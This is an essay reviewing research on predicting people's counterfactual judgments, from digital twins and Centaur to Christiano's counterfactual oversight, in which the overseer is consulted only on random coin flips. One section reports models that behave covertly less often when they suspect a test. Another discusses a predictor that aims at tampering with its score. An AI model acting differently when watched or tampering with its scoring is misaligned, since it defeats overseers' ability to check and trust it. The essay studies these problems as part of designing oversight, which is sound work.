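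A withheld answer stands in for counterfactual behaviour because the predictor never saw it, but the person did give it, so anyone can check the prediction. We learn more from a correct prediction when the withheld case is less like the observed ones, and when the baseline, the score someone could get knowing nothing about the person, is lower.

### Groups

Suppose 60% of warehouse supervisors would approve the plan to send cartons down the chute. A reasoner who answers "60%" is exactly right about the group but has said very little about whether the overseer would approve. Averages are much easier to predict than individuals, because errors about individuals largely cancel in a group.

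*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys without using any individual's records. The paper measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each answer. If 60% say yes and 40% say no, a prediction of 55% and 45% has a distance of 0.05. On withheld questions from surveys of a kind it had trained on, the system's distance was 0.0449, compared with 0.0509 for a statistical model using demographic facts and 0.0556 for predicting the national figure for every group.

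So the crudest guess was fairly close. On a separate set of new questions, the system's distance was 0.0468. Two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, did better with only a few examples, with distances of 0.0369 and 0.0331.

### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took a personality test, played some games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. Two weeks later they did all of these again, except the interview.

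The first version of the study, from 2024, reported that a language model given a person's interview could reproduce their survey answers 85% as accurately as the person did two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and the figures below come from those newer simulations.

Given a person's interview and their answers to other survey questions, the model predicted 72.8% of the withheld survey answers correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and a model given only demographic facts such as age and political party scored 60.4%. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the model's accuracy was about two thirds of the way from the most-common-answer score to the participants' own consistency.

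That consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. Suppose the overseer approves a certain kind of plan 90% of the time, at random. Two of her verdicts will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. A model that nearly matches a person's retest consistency may therefore still have considerable room for improvement.

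The model had not seen the withheld questions, but the interviews covered many of the same subjects. Although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with each other, they estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A much shorter interview also provided most of the useful information. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the accuracy of the interview-only predictions fell from 69.4% to 67.1%.

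The results were very different for five well-known economics games, in which participants decided how much money to share, or whether to trust or cooperate with another player. With choices placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the model given both the two-hour interview and the long survey was off by 0.29 on average. This was no better than predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28, or using demographic facts alone, which gave 0.27. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible.

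The simulated players stuck too closely to the choices that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their choices under particular incentives. If so, a goal model built from what the overseer says she cares about could also fail to show how her values affect her choices when she has to give something up.

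### The same people in new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well a long record of one person's answers predicts that person's responses in new studies. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics, and told to answer as that person would. Of the more than 2,000 Americans who had supplied these records, 1,784 took part in a set of 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

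The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 gives 0.833. The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for the same language model with no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts. The difference between the twins and the model given demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

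For each question, they also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. The correlation averaged 0.197 for twins given the full record, 0.145 for twins given demographic facts, and 0.080 for twins given no personal information. The full record helped tell people apart, though not by much.

Two models can be equally accurate even if their predictions correlate differently with people's answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by 1 point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. That order may be enough for the warehouse machine to choose which of two overseers to consult about a risky plan, but it isn't enough to predict whether one of them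 would say yes.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a model trained further on the participants' earlier answers did no better than the original model, GPT-4.1, at its best setting. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information (a difference of 0.175) than to those of the people they were meant to represent (0.252).

One of the 19 studies shows how hard it is to be sure that a test is new. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training text described the classic experiment. Even if a question is missing from a person's record, the predictor's training text can still contain it along with its usual answer.

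*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses the same 500-question records to learn explicit rules for which earlier answers should affect a prediction, and in which direction. The rules carried over to new people and new products in a pricing task, but the paper doesn't claim that they carry over to other kinds of task.

### What is particular to one person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why predictions can look accurate while containing very little information about the person. They divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Part of the deviation is stable, meaning it would reappear if the person were asked again, and the rest is noise. The stable part combines the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people with a remainder specific to that person and that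 question.

For example, suppose supervisors rate the chute plan at 60 out of 100 on average, and the overseer rates it at 25, a deviation of −35. Perhaps −5 of that is passing irritation. Another −4 is there because she rates most plans 4 points lower than other supervisors do. The remaining −26 is specific to her and this chute, and might come from the promise she made to the driver.

To estimate the typical sizes of these parts, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the people in the 500-question study had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They measured how much of the variance in deviations each part accounts for:

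- noise: 38.8%
- the person's general tendency: 6.4%
- stable and particular to the person and the question: 54.8%

These figures are relevant to how often a person's own inconsistency limits prediction. Nearly two fifths of the variance in how people differed from the average didn't last a month, although some of that may come from careless answers or real changes of mind. More than half of the variance lasted and was specific to the question.

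The digital twins recovered about a tenth of this lasting, question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it. Most of what the twins missed was therefore predictable, at least from that earlier answer, but no such answer exists for a situation that never arose.

Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a baseline that ignores the person and gives the average of other participants' answers. The baseline scored higher in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one of these, Peng and colleagues' set of new studies, the twins scored 75.8 and the baseline 76.9. This also explains how digital twins can come close to people's own consistency, as earlier evaluations had found. On the 500-question data, the twins reached 89.0% of the participants' retest accuracy, but the average answer reached 92.6%.

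The baseline has an unfair advantage as a practical tool because it uses other people's answers to the same question. No one has asked a hundred supervisors about this chute, so the warehouse machine has no average to look up, and a language model may be the best predictor it has. The comparison is still a good test of how much of a model's accuracy comes from knowing the person.

Some of the information missing from the language models' predictions is in the records, but the models don't use it. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that learned from other participants how earlier records relate to answers on each question. On the 500-question data, it explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.28% for the language model. Because of noise, no predictor could explain more than 61.2%, so the statistical model also left about three quarters of the predictable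 variance unexplained. It again needed other people's answers to the target question.

The language model did much better when the question resembled something in the record. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific differences it recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, they accounted for 0.4 points, although people's answers were almost as stable on those questions.

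This may explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Their interviews and surveys covered much the same ground as the withheld questions, and their model, given both, agreed with the person more often than a simulation with no personal information did (73% against 64%). They also used a much newer language model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the questions. But the newer model predicted choices in the money games no better than the average choice did, which suggests that the kind of question matters a good deal.

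Training on human answers can produce gains that disappear in new studies. Ahn and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had trained on answers from 170 studies. It explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations on those studies, but only 0.73% on 40 held-out studies. A general model with no such training explained 1.50% on the first set and 1.77% on the second. Testing only on the familiar studies would have made the trained model look far better than the general one at telling people apart.

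Few researchers check for this. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested only average answers and 11 tested the spread of answers. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none reported the baseline that ignores the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem in predictions of personality from people's writing. Average errors were often low because the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical, and only a few combinations of model and personality trait gave clear signs of predicting the individual.

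### The next choice in an experiment

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in many kinds of psychological experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training the language model Llama on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

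Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by the probability it gave to the choice that the person actually made. They report the average negative logarithm of this probability, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 on participants left out of its training, the same as a predictor that gave the actual choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%, every time. The corresponding probability was 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

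Binz and colleagues then tried experiments further from the training data. Centaur had trained on a task in which players choose spaceships to search planets for treasure. When the same task was retold as a story about magic carpets, the typical probability was 60% for Centaur, 53% for Llama and 54% for the specialised model. In a game with three options, when the closest training games had two, Centaur reached 66%, Llama 54% and the specialised model 38%. Guessing would give 33%, so the specialised model did little better than chance and Llama is the more demanding comparison. In logical reasoning, which they had deliberately kept out of the training, Centaur reached 19% and Llama 15%, with no specialised model available for comparison.

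These are real tests of prediction in altered situations, and Centaur passed them. But at each step its input included what the person had just done in the altered situation. The warehouse machine has no such input when it predicts how the overseer would respond to her first fire.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict a person's next choice well from her earlier ones, yet fail to behave like her when it runs by itself. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times. The left one pays better for the first 50 rounds, and the right one pays better after that. She plays left for 55 rounds, then right for the other 45. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of her last 99 choices right and misses only the switch. But if the rule started on the left and played by itself, it would choose left every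 time, because it doesn't include how she learns from the payouts.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game on its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. The untrained Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but adapted in a more human way. In another game from Centaur's training, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find, but Centaur playing on its own didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same game, and similar average winnings (54.1 points for Centaur and 52.8 for people). The two groups measured different features of play, and a simulation can match people on one feature but not another.

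Namazova and colleagues also tried a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on. Players have to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. A specialised model predicted people's next choices better than Centaur did, and also played more like them. Centaur kept following the old rule, or lost track of the right one, substantially more often than people do.

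In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well and replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted participants' original choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks. In two of them, it did so even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of choices. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues in the sequences, such as how often people repeat a choice, and doesn't really understand the instructions.

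The test with the letter J is less damaging than it first seems, because the transcript still showed the participant choosing other letters, and a sensible reader would have concluded that this person was ignoring the instruction. The test that left only the choices is harder to dismiss. But Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. A commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought that four tasks couldn't refute the wider programme, but that they had shifted the burden of proof. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of thought, so it is on the way to a unified model of behaviour and not of the mind.

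### Systems that can be run again

An engineer can return an AI model to an earlier state and ask it a different question, which nobody can do with the overseer. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that can rewind a small artificial agent, change one thing and let the agent continue. The simulator can also keep the same random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in the run. Keeping the seed is equivalent to keeping the hidden coin in the example of persons A and B, so even retrospective counterfactuals become testable.

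In one experiment, two agents had learned to fetch a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. At first, the floor was sand whenever the pill was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right. When the pill was on the left, both agents went left with probability 0.996. The researchers then set the position of the pill independently of the floor. One agent still went to a pill on the left with probability 0.996, but for the other the probability fell to 0.536, because it had been following the floor. An observer could not have told the two agents apart by watching them only in the original mazes, where the floor always matched the pill's position.

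Another agent had learned to collect a reward that always lay in the southern part of a room. It succeeded with probability 0.986 there, 0.711 when the reward was in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. An agent that had trained with rewards all over the room succeeded about 99% of the time everywhere. The agent trained only in the south could still collect some rewards elsewhere, but it was less reliable further from where it had trained, and no one could have predicted this from its record of successes.

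Déletang and colleagues also considered what to do when the agent can't be run again. An unknown agent goes through the only open gate into a room with a red pill and a green one, and takes the red. Would it have taken red if the other gate, leading to an identical room, had been open instead? The researchers trained two reference agents, one that likes red and one that likes green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Each takes its favourite colour with probability 0.996. Having seen one red choice, the probability of another is

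0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992.

The answer depends heavily on which types are on the list. Suppose a third, equally common type takes red in the right-hand room and green in the left-hand one. After a red choice in the right-hand room, this type would be as probable as the red-lover, and the predicted chance of red in the left-hand room would drop to about one half. Déletang and colleagues accept that claims of this sort aren't meaningful without a suitable reference population, which for the overseer is other people.

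In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on a record of its behaviour, even when the second model was generally more capable. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that the second hadn't learned from the record. The method failed on more complex tasks and on cases unlike those in training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in models' judgments about grammar and word prediction, and found none over a closely similar model.

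Looking inside a language model can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly. They intervened on its internal activity to identify the parts that produced its answers on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, checking these parts gave better predictions than using internal features with no known causal role. This is a small-scale example of the advantage one would hope for from a physical model. But the method needs the activity that the new input produces, as do methods that work out a mouse's choice from its brain activity.

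### When the system recognises a test

An AI model may also behave differently because somebody is watching. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, describes training models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information or secretly breaking rules. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement may have been an effect of being tested. Suppose a system acts covertly in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Testers will see covert action in 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 ×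 0.1, or about 0.6% of cases. More tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise, but it will still be wrong for real use. The overseer also knows about the cameras, and may sign for deliveries more carefully because of them.

### Which premises the results support

Every predictor tested on people was far from a physical model, so the results can't show how well a reasoner with detailed knowledge of a brain would do. They are still relevant to several premises of the argument that ordinary behaviour is enough to predict what a person would do.

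The retests give some support to the idea that the same mechanism produces a person's old and new responses. People's differences from the average mostly lasted for a month, though the noise was large enough to make many individual answers unpredictable. The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary behaviour narrows down the candidate mechanisms. Interviews clearly improved predictions of related opinions, and records of earlier answers contained more information about people than language models extracted from them. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the weakness of current reasoners, and better ones may reduce it.

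These tests count most against the premise that the remaining candidates agree about the new case. The two agents in the maze had indistinguishable records but acted differently as soon as the pill moved. With people, knowledge of the individual helped predict answers to related questions but helped little or not at all in the money games and in most of the new studies. Computing a prediction was not the obstacle in any of these tests, and neither was stating the case, since the researchers wrote the questions themselves. However, those questions were far simpler to state than a fire in a warehouse.

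In the table, the percentages for Centaur are the typical probabilities it gave to people's actual choices.

| Study | What the predictor had | What it predicted | How new the case was | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* | Group-level data | A group's answers | New questions, familiar surveys | Distance 0.0556 (national figure) | Distance 0.0449 |
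| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey | One person's survey answers | New questions, related subjects | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 72.8%; retest 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey | One person's choices in money games | New kind of task | Error 0.28 (average choice) | Error 0.29; retest 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues | Over 500 earlier answers | One person's answers in 19 studies | New studies | Accuracy 0.746, correlation 0.145 (demographic facts) | Accuracy 0.748, correlation 0.197 |
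| Ahn and colleagues | Demographic facts, after training on 170 studies | One person's answers in 40 studies | New studies | Accuracy 73.3 (others' average answer) | Accuracy 71.4 |
| Binz and colleagues | The person's choices so far | Next choice | New people, familiar experiments | 57% (specialised models) | 64% |
| Binz and colleagues | The person's choices so far | Next choice | New story, same task | 54% (specialised model) | 60% |
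| Binz and colleagues | The person's choices so far | Next choice | Three options instead of two | 54% (Llama) | 66% |
| Binz and colleagues | The person's responses so far | Next response | Logical reasoning, absent from training | 15% (Llama) | 19% |
| Déletang and colleagues | One choice and two reference agents | An agent's choice of pill | Other gate open, identical room | 0.5 (before any observation) | Probability 0.992 |

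## Checking predictions by occasionally asking the person

The studies of people tested predictors on questions that researchers had chosen, but anyone who relies on a predictor also needs to know how well it does on the decisions it is used for. Christiano's essay on Arbital describes a way to measure this, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop. Each time the warehouse machine has a plan that needs the overseer's judgment, it goes through three steps.

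1. Flip a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, for example 0.001%.
2. Predict what the overseer would say if the coin came up heads, and act on that prediction however the coin has landed.
3. If the coin landed heads, show her the plan with its context and record what she says.

Her answer can come long after the machine has acted, so she has time to think. Christiano notes that a group could answer instead, even a whole democracy. But a late answer can't stop the plan. If the machine wrongly predicts approval, the cartons go down the chute even when the coin lands heads. Her answer is useful because it tests the prediction and gives the predictor data to learn from.

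### What the coin changes

Conditional probability couldn't say what the overseer would have answered on an evening when nobody was going to ask her. The coin solves this by giving every plan a small chance of reaching her. Let C be 1 for heads, x the plan and Y her answer. Because neither the plan nor her mood affects the coin,

P(Y | do(C=1), x) = P(Y | C=1, x).

The left side is what she would say if somebody set the coin to heads, which is the counterfactual the machine needs. The right side is an ordinary conditional prediction, which can be checked against her answer each time she is consulted. The two sides differed for the warning light on her console because it came on mainly for dangerous plans. The designer also no longer has to invent a reason for somebody to ask her, since the coin flip provides one.

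This works only if the predictor can't work out the coin tosses in advance. Otherwise it might predict accurately for the plans she was going to see and badly for the rest, and her answers wouldn't reveal the bad predictions. Christiano's follow-up essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes making the random draw after the learner has made its decision. The cases she judges are then a random subset of the cases the machine handles.

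Ordinary machine learning often lacks this safeguard. Developers train a system on labelled data and put it to use, but conditions can then change, or the labelled data can contain a coincidence, like the floor that misled one of the agents in the maze. Random checks during use will start to include cases where the coincidence no longer holds. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers for this, but he wanted to know that a nearly perfect solution exists for extreme cases.

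Her answer also has to be independent of the prediction. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If everybody trusts an oracle that forecasts a fall in a share price, the forecast can cause the fall. A counterfactual oracle learns only from randomly chosen episodes in which nobody sees its answer. One reply notes that this may fail if several groups run such oracles and choose their episodes independently, because the other oracles' forecasts still move the price.

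The overseer could confirm a prediction in a similar way. Suppose the machine predicts that she would approve of using the chute, and uses it. The cartons arrive intact, and when she reviews the plan the next day, she may approve it because it went well. To keep her answer independent, the machine should show her the plan as it stood beforehand, without the prediction or the outcome.

### A hundred correct predictions

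At 0.001%, ten million decisions lead to about 100 consultations. Suppose the machine predicted all 100 answers correctly. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a record is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

If all 100 answers checked are right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, so the machine could have made nearly 300,000 mistakes. A crude predictor that always predicts approval could achieve the same record. If the overseer would approve 97% of plans, its chance of getting 100 answers right in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

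Consulting her more often lowers the bound, as these figures for ten million decisions and a perfect record show.

| Chance of heads | Consultations | Upper bound on error rate | Mistakes that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

If the coin lands heads with probability p, a perfect record is consistent with up to about 3/p mistakes. Making more decisions at the same p lowers the bound on the error rate, but not this number. At ten minutes each, 100 consultations take her about two working days, and 10,000 take most of a working year.

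Christiano argues that if the learner behaves well on the cases the person checks, it must behave well on the others. This holds for its average performance, within these bounds, but the checks can miss a few rare and very harmful mistakes. Suppose the machine always wrongly predicts approval when a driver is standing below the chute, which happens once in 100,000 decisions. In ten million decisions it makes this mistake 100 times. If each decision has a 0.001% chance of being checked, the chance of catching even one of these mistakes is about 0.1%. Raising the rate to 0.1% for every plan increases that chance to only about 10% and would require 10,000 consultations.

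Sampling high-stakes cases more often requires far fewer consultations. Suppose a sensor flags every plan carried out near a person, which is one plan in a thousand, and the machine asks about each flagged plan with a 5% chance. That adds about 500 consultations, and the chance of catching the mistake about the driver at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But dangerous kinds of plans that the sensor doesn't flag are no easier to catch than before. Anyone estimating the overall error rate also has to give each flagged case less weight, because flagged cases are overrepresented in the sample.

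In an interview in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano suggests asking about the decisions where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. His example is a phone that has just interrupted a call with a calendar alert for the first time and is uncertain whether that was a good idea. Such questions should improve the predictor faster than random ones, but they would rarely reveal where it is confident and wrong, which choosing questions by coin flip can do. The coin flip also corrects some errors that an overcautious machine would otherwise keep making, because it sometimes requires the machine to show the person a plan that it predicts they will veto.

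We can use the coin to test predictions only about decisions that come up. We can test a prediction of what she would say if asked about this plan, but we can't test what she would say about a plan during a fire until there is a fire. Even then, the first prediction will probably go unchecked.

### Predicting Bob

Christiano also considers a bolder instruction: "Predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you." He suggests that a predictor that could handle such extreme counterfactuals might remove the need for a human overseer. He thinks this wouldn't change the details of the proposal much, but he conservatively assumes that somebody has to set up a real experiment.

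The coin toss can't be used to check predictions of the trained Bob's answer, because nobody has trained him. The predictor has to infer from his ordinary behaviour how he learns, then work out how the training would have changed him and how he would judge the plan afterwards. It therefore relies on the whole argument from behaviour to brain, including how a brain changes, and if it is wrong about those changes, no answer from Bob will ever reveal the mistake. The designer also has to specify the training, since a week with the present overseer and a year in the safety office might produce quite different judgments.

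Testing the predictor on a random sample of employees could restore part of the check. Suppose the warehouse has a thousand employees. The managers use the predictor to forecast how each would judge certain plans after training, then train twenty chosen at random and ask them. Their answers show how well the predictor works for employees in general, and Bob could have been one of those chosen, but they don't show whether it accounts for anything peculiar to him.

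### Practice and training data

One of Christiano's two reasons for not reducing consultation to zero is that an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what she is supposed to be doing. He considers keeping her in practice a very weak requirement, because it depends on how often she is asked in total, not on how often each machine asks. If a thousand machines each form 5,000 plans a day, and each plan has a 0.001% chance of being referred to her, she gets about 50 questions a day, although each machine asks only about once in 20 days.

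Asking too often can also make her judgment worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so mistakes mattered less to them, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, we would expect refusals to fall this way if people stopped reading the requests.

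A predictor trained on those testers' answers would learn to approve dangerous commands, and would usually predict their answers correctly. The warehouse designer presumably wants to predict the answer the overseer would give if she had time to think, so the consultations must give her that time. Consulting her less often makes this easier, though it weakens the statistical check.

The other reason to consult her is to get training data, which a weak predictor needs more of than a strong one. Her answers can be used to train many similar machines, which spreads the effort of collecting them. Christiano expects many systems to be able to use some general information but still need some direct observations of her.

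### Strong and weak predictors

Christiano thinks that, given a strong predictor, the predicted overseer may be better than the real one, because the predictor can predict what she would say after thinking for longer. Any failure then comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that she would also have made. He is confident that good enough predictors will exist by the time AI reaches broadly human level, since predicting her judgment never takes superhuman ability. The tests on people give some reason for doubt, because language models very capable at other tasks still missed most of what was particular to each person.

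A weak predictor makes mistakes that the person being modelled would have caught. Christiano thinks it may still do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure, and he proposes a test. Researchers would record the circumstances of real decisions, have people consider them at length, and compare how well the machine and a person deciding on the spot predict the considered verdicts. This would test predictions about an hour of reflection, but not about centuries of it.

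Christiano also claims that a system with a weak predictor won't fail by having different preferences from the overseer's. The forum post on counterfactual oracles questions this, because an approximate prediction of a human might describe a human-like agent with values that no human has. Taylor's predictor that wrongly inferred a wish for a clear floor would be an example. Christiano's claim seems right about what the system is meant to predict, but a predictor that makes its predictions by inferring goals can still act on the wrong ones.

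The post and its replies also discuss what the predictor is aiming at. Training favours systems whose output matches her recorded answer. One such system might try to match her answer, while another might try to get a good score from the computer that compares the answers. They behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with the score. The author concludes that telling them apart may require looking inside them, for much the same reason that observations from ordinary days couldn't distinguish f from g.

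Other researchers consider imitating people relatively safe. In forum discussions, critics worry that a learner could gain a general ability to plan before it learns the limits within which people plan. Defenders answer that the person's record rules out ruthless planning almost immediately, because she has never tried to take over anything. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Even if they are right, an imitator could still misjudge the chute.

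### When to ask instead

In Christiano's procedure, the coin flip alone determines when to consult her. In recent work on AI assistants, the decision depends on how useful an answer would be. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant calculates how much better it expects to do with the answer than without it, and asks the user when that improvement outweighs the burden of answering.

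Suppose using the chute saves ten minutes compared with carrying the cartons by hand, and the machine is 90% sure that the overseer would approve. Using it against her wishes would be as bad as losing 20 minutes, and asking her takes five minutes of her time. Using the chute without asking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes on average. If the machine asked, it would use the chute only if she approved, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes on average before subtracting her time. Her answer adds two minutes, which is less than the five it takes, so the machine shouldn't ask.

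If the harm were equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, the expected gain from using the chute without asking would be 9 − 100 = −91 minutes, so the machine would carry the cartons instead and gain nothing. With her answer, the expected gain is again 9 minutes instead of 0, so the machine should ask. It is 90% sure in both cases, so no fixed confidence threshold gives the right decision in both. Dong and colleagues found that their rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and booking flights.

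*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied about half of the preferences, almost as many as one that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results may not carry over to real people. Correcting the assistant afterwards also can't replace asking first if the action has already broken something.

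An assistant can also search records for the answer instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice for several agents that share one person's attention. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer's answer is somewhere in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. The next has a 17% chance after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point it is better to ask. An agent with other work to do may do best to ask early, because the overseer can answer while it works. Which question she should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking them by scoring each one separately isn't optimal.

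These calculations rely on the machine's own estimate of how she would answer. In the example with harm worth 1,000 minutes, a machine that put the chance of her approval at 99.9% would gain only one minute from asking, so it would use the chute. If the true chance was 90%, it would lose 91 minutes on average. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if the answer changes no belief, permission or value of an action. A machine that put the chance at 100% would therefore calculate no benefit from most of the questions the coin makes it ask, although those questions can show that its estimate is wrong. Her answer can also matter for permission, because if the warehouse rules require her consent, a correct prediction that she would give it isn't enough.

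A more cautious rule is to ask when plausible models of her disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the person with the remaining probability. One way to do this is to give each response the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. On an ordinary day, f and g agree, no probability remains, and the machine doesn't ask. When the fire alarm rings, f gives a veto a probability of 0.01 and g gives it 0.99. The lowest probabilities for a veto and an approval are then both 0.01, so the machine asks with probability 0.98.

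Cohen and Hutter prove that the questions quickly become rarer, and they prove an upper limit on how likely the machine is to bring about events that would have been unlikely if the person had acted throughout. But the machine asks about the fire only if it still counts g as plausible. If a simplicity prior has given g a millionth of f's weight, and the machine ignores models with less than a ten-thousandth, it will act on f's prediction without asking.
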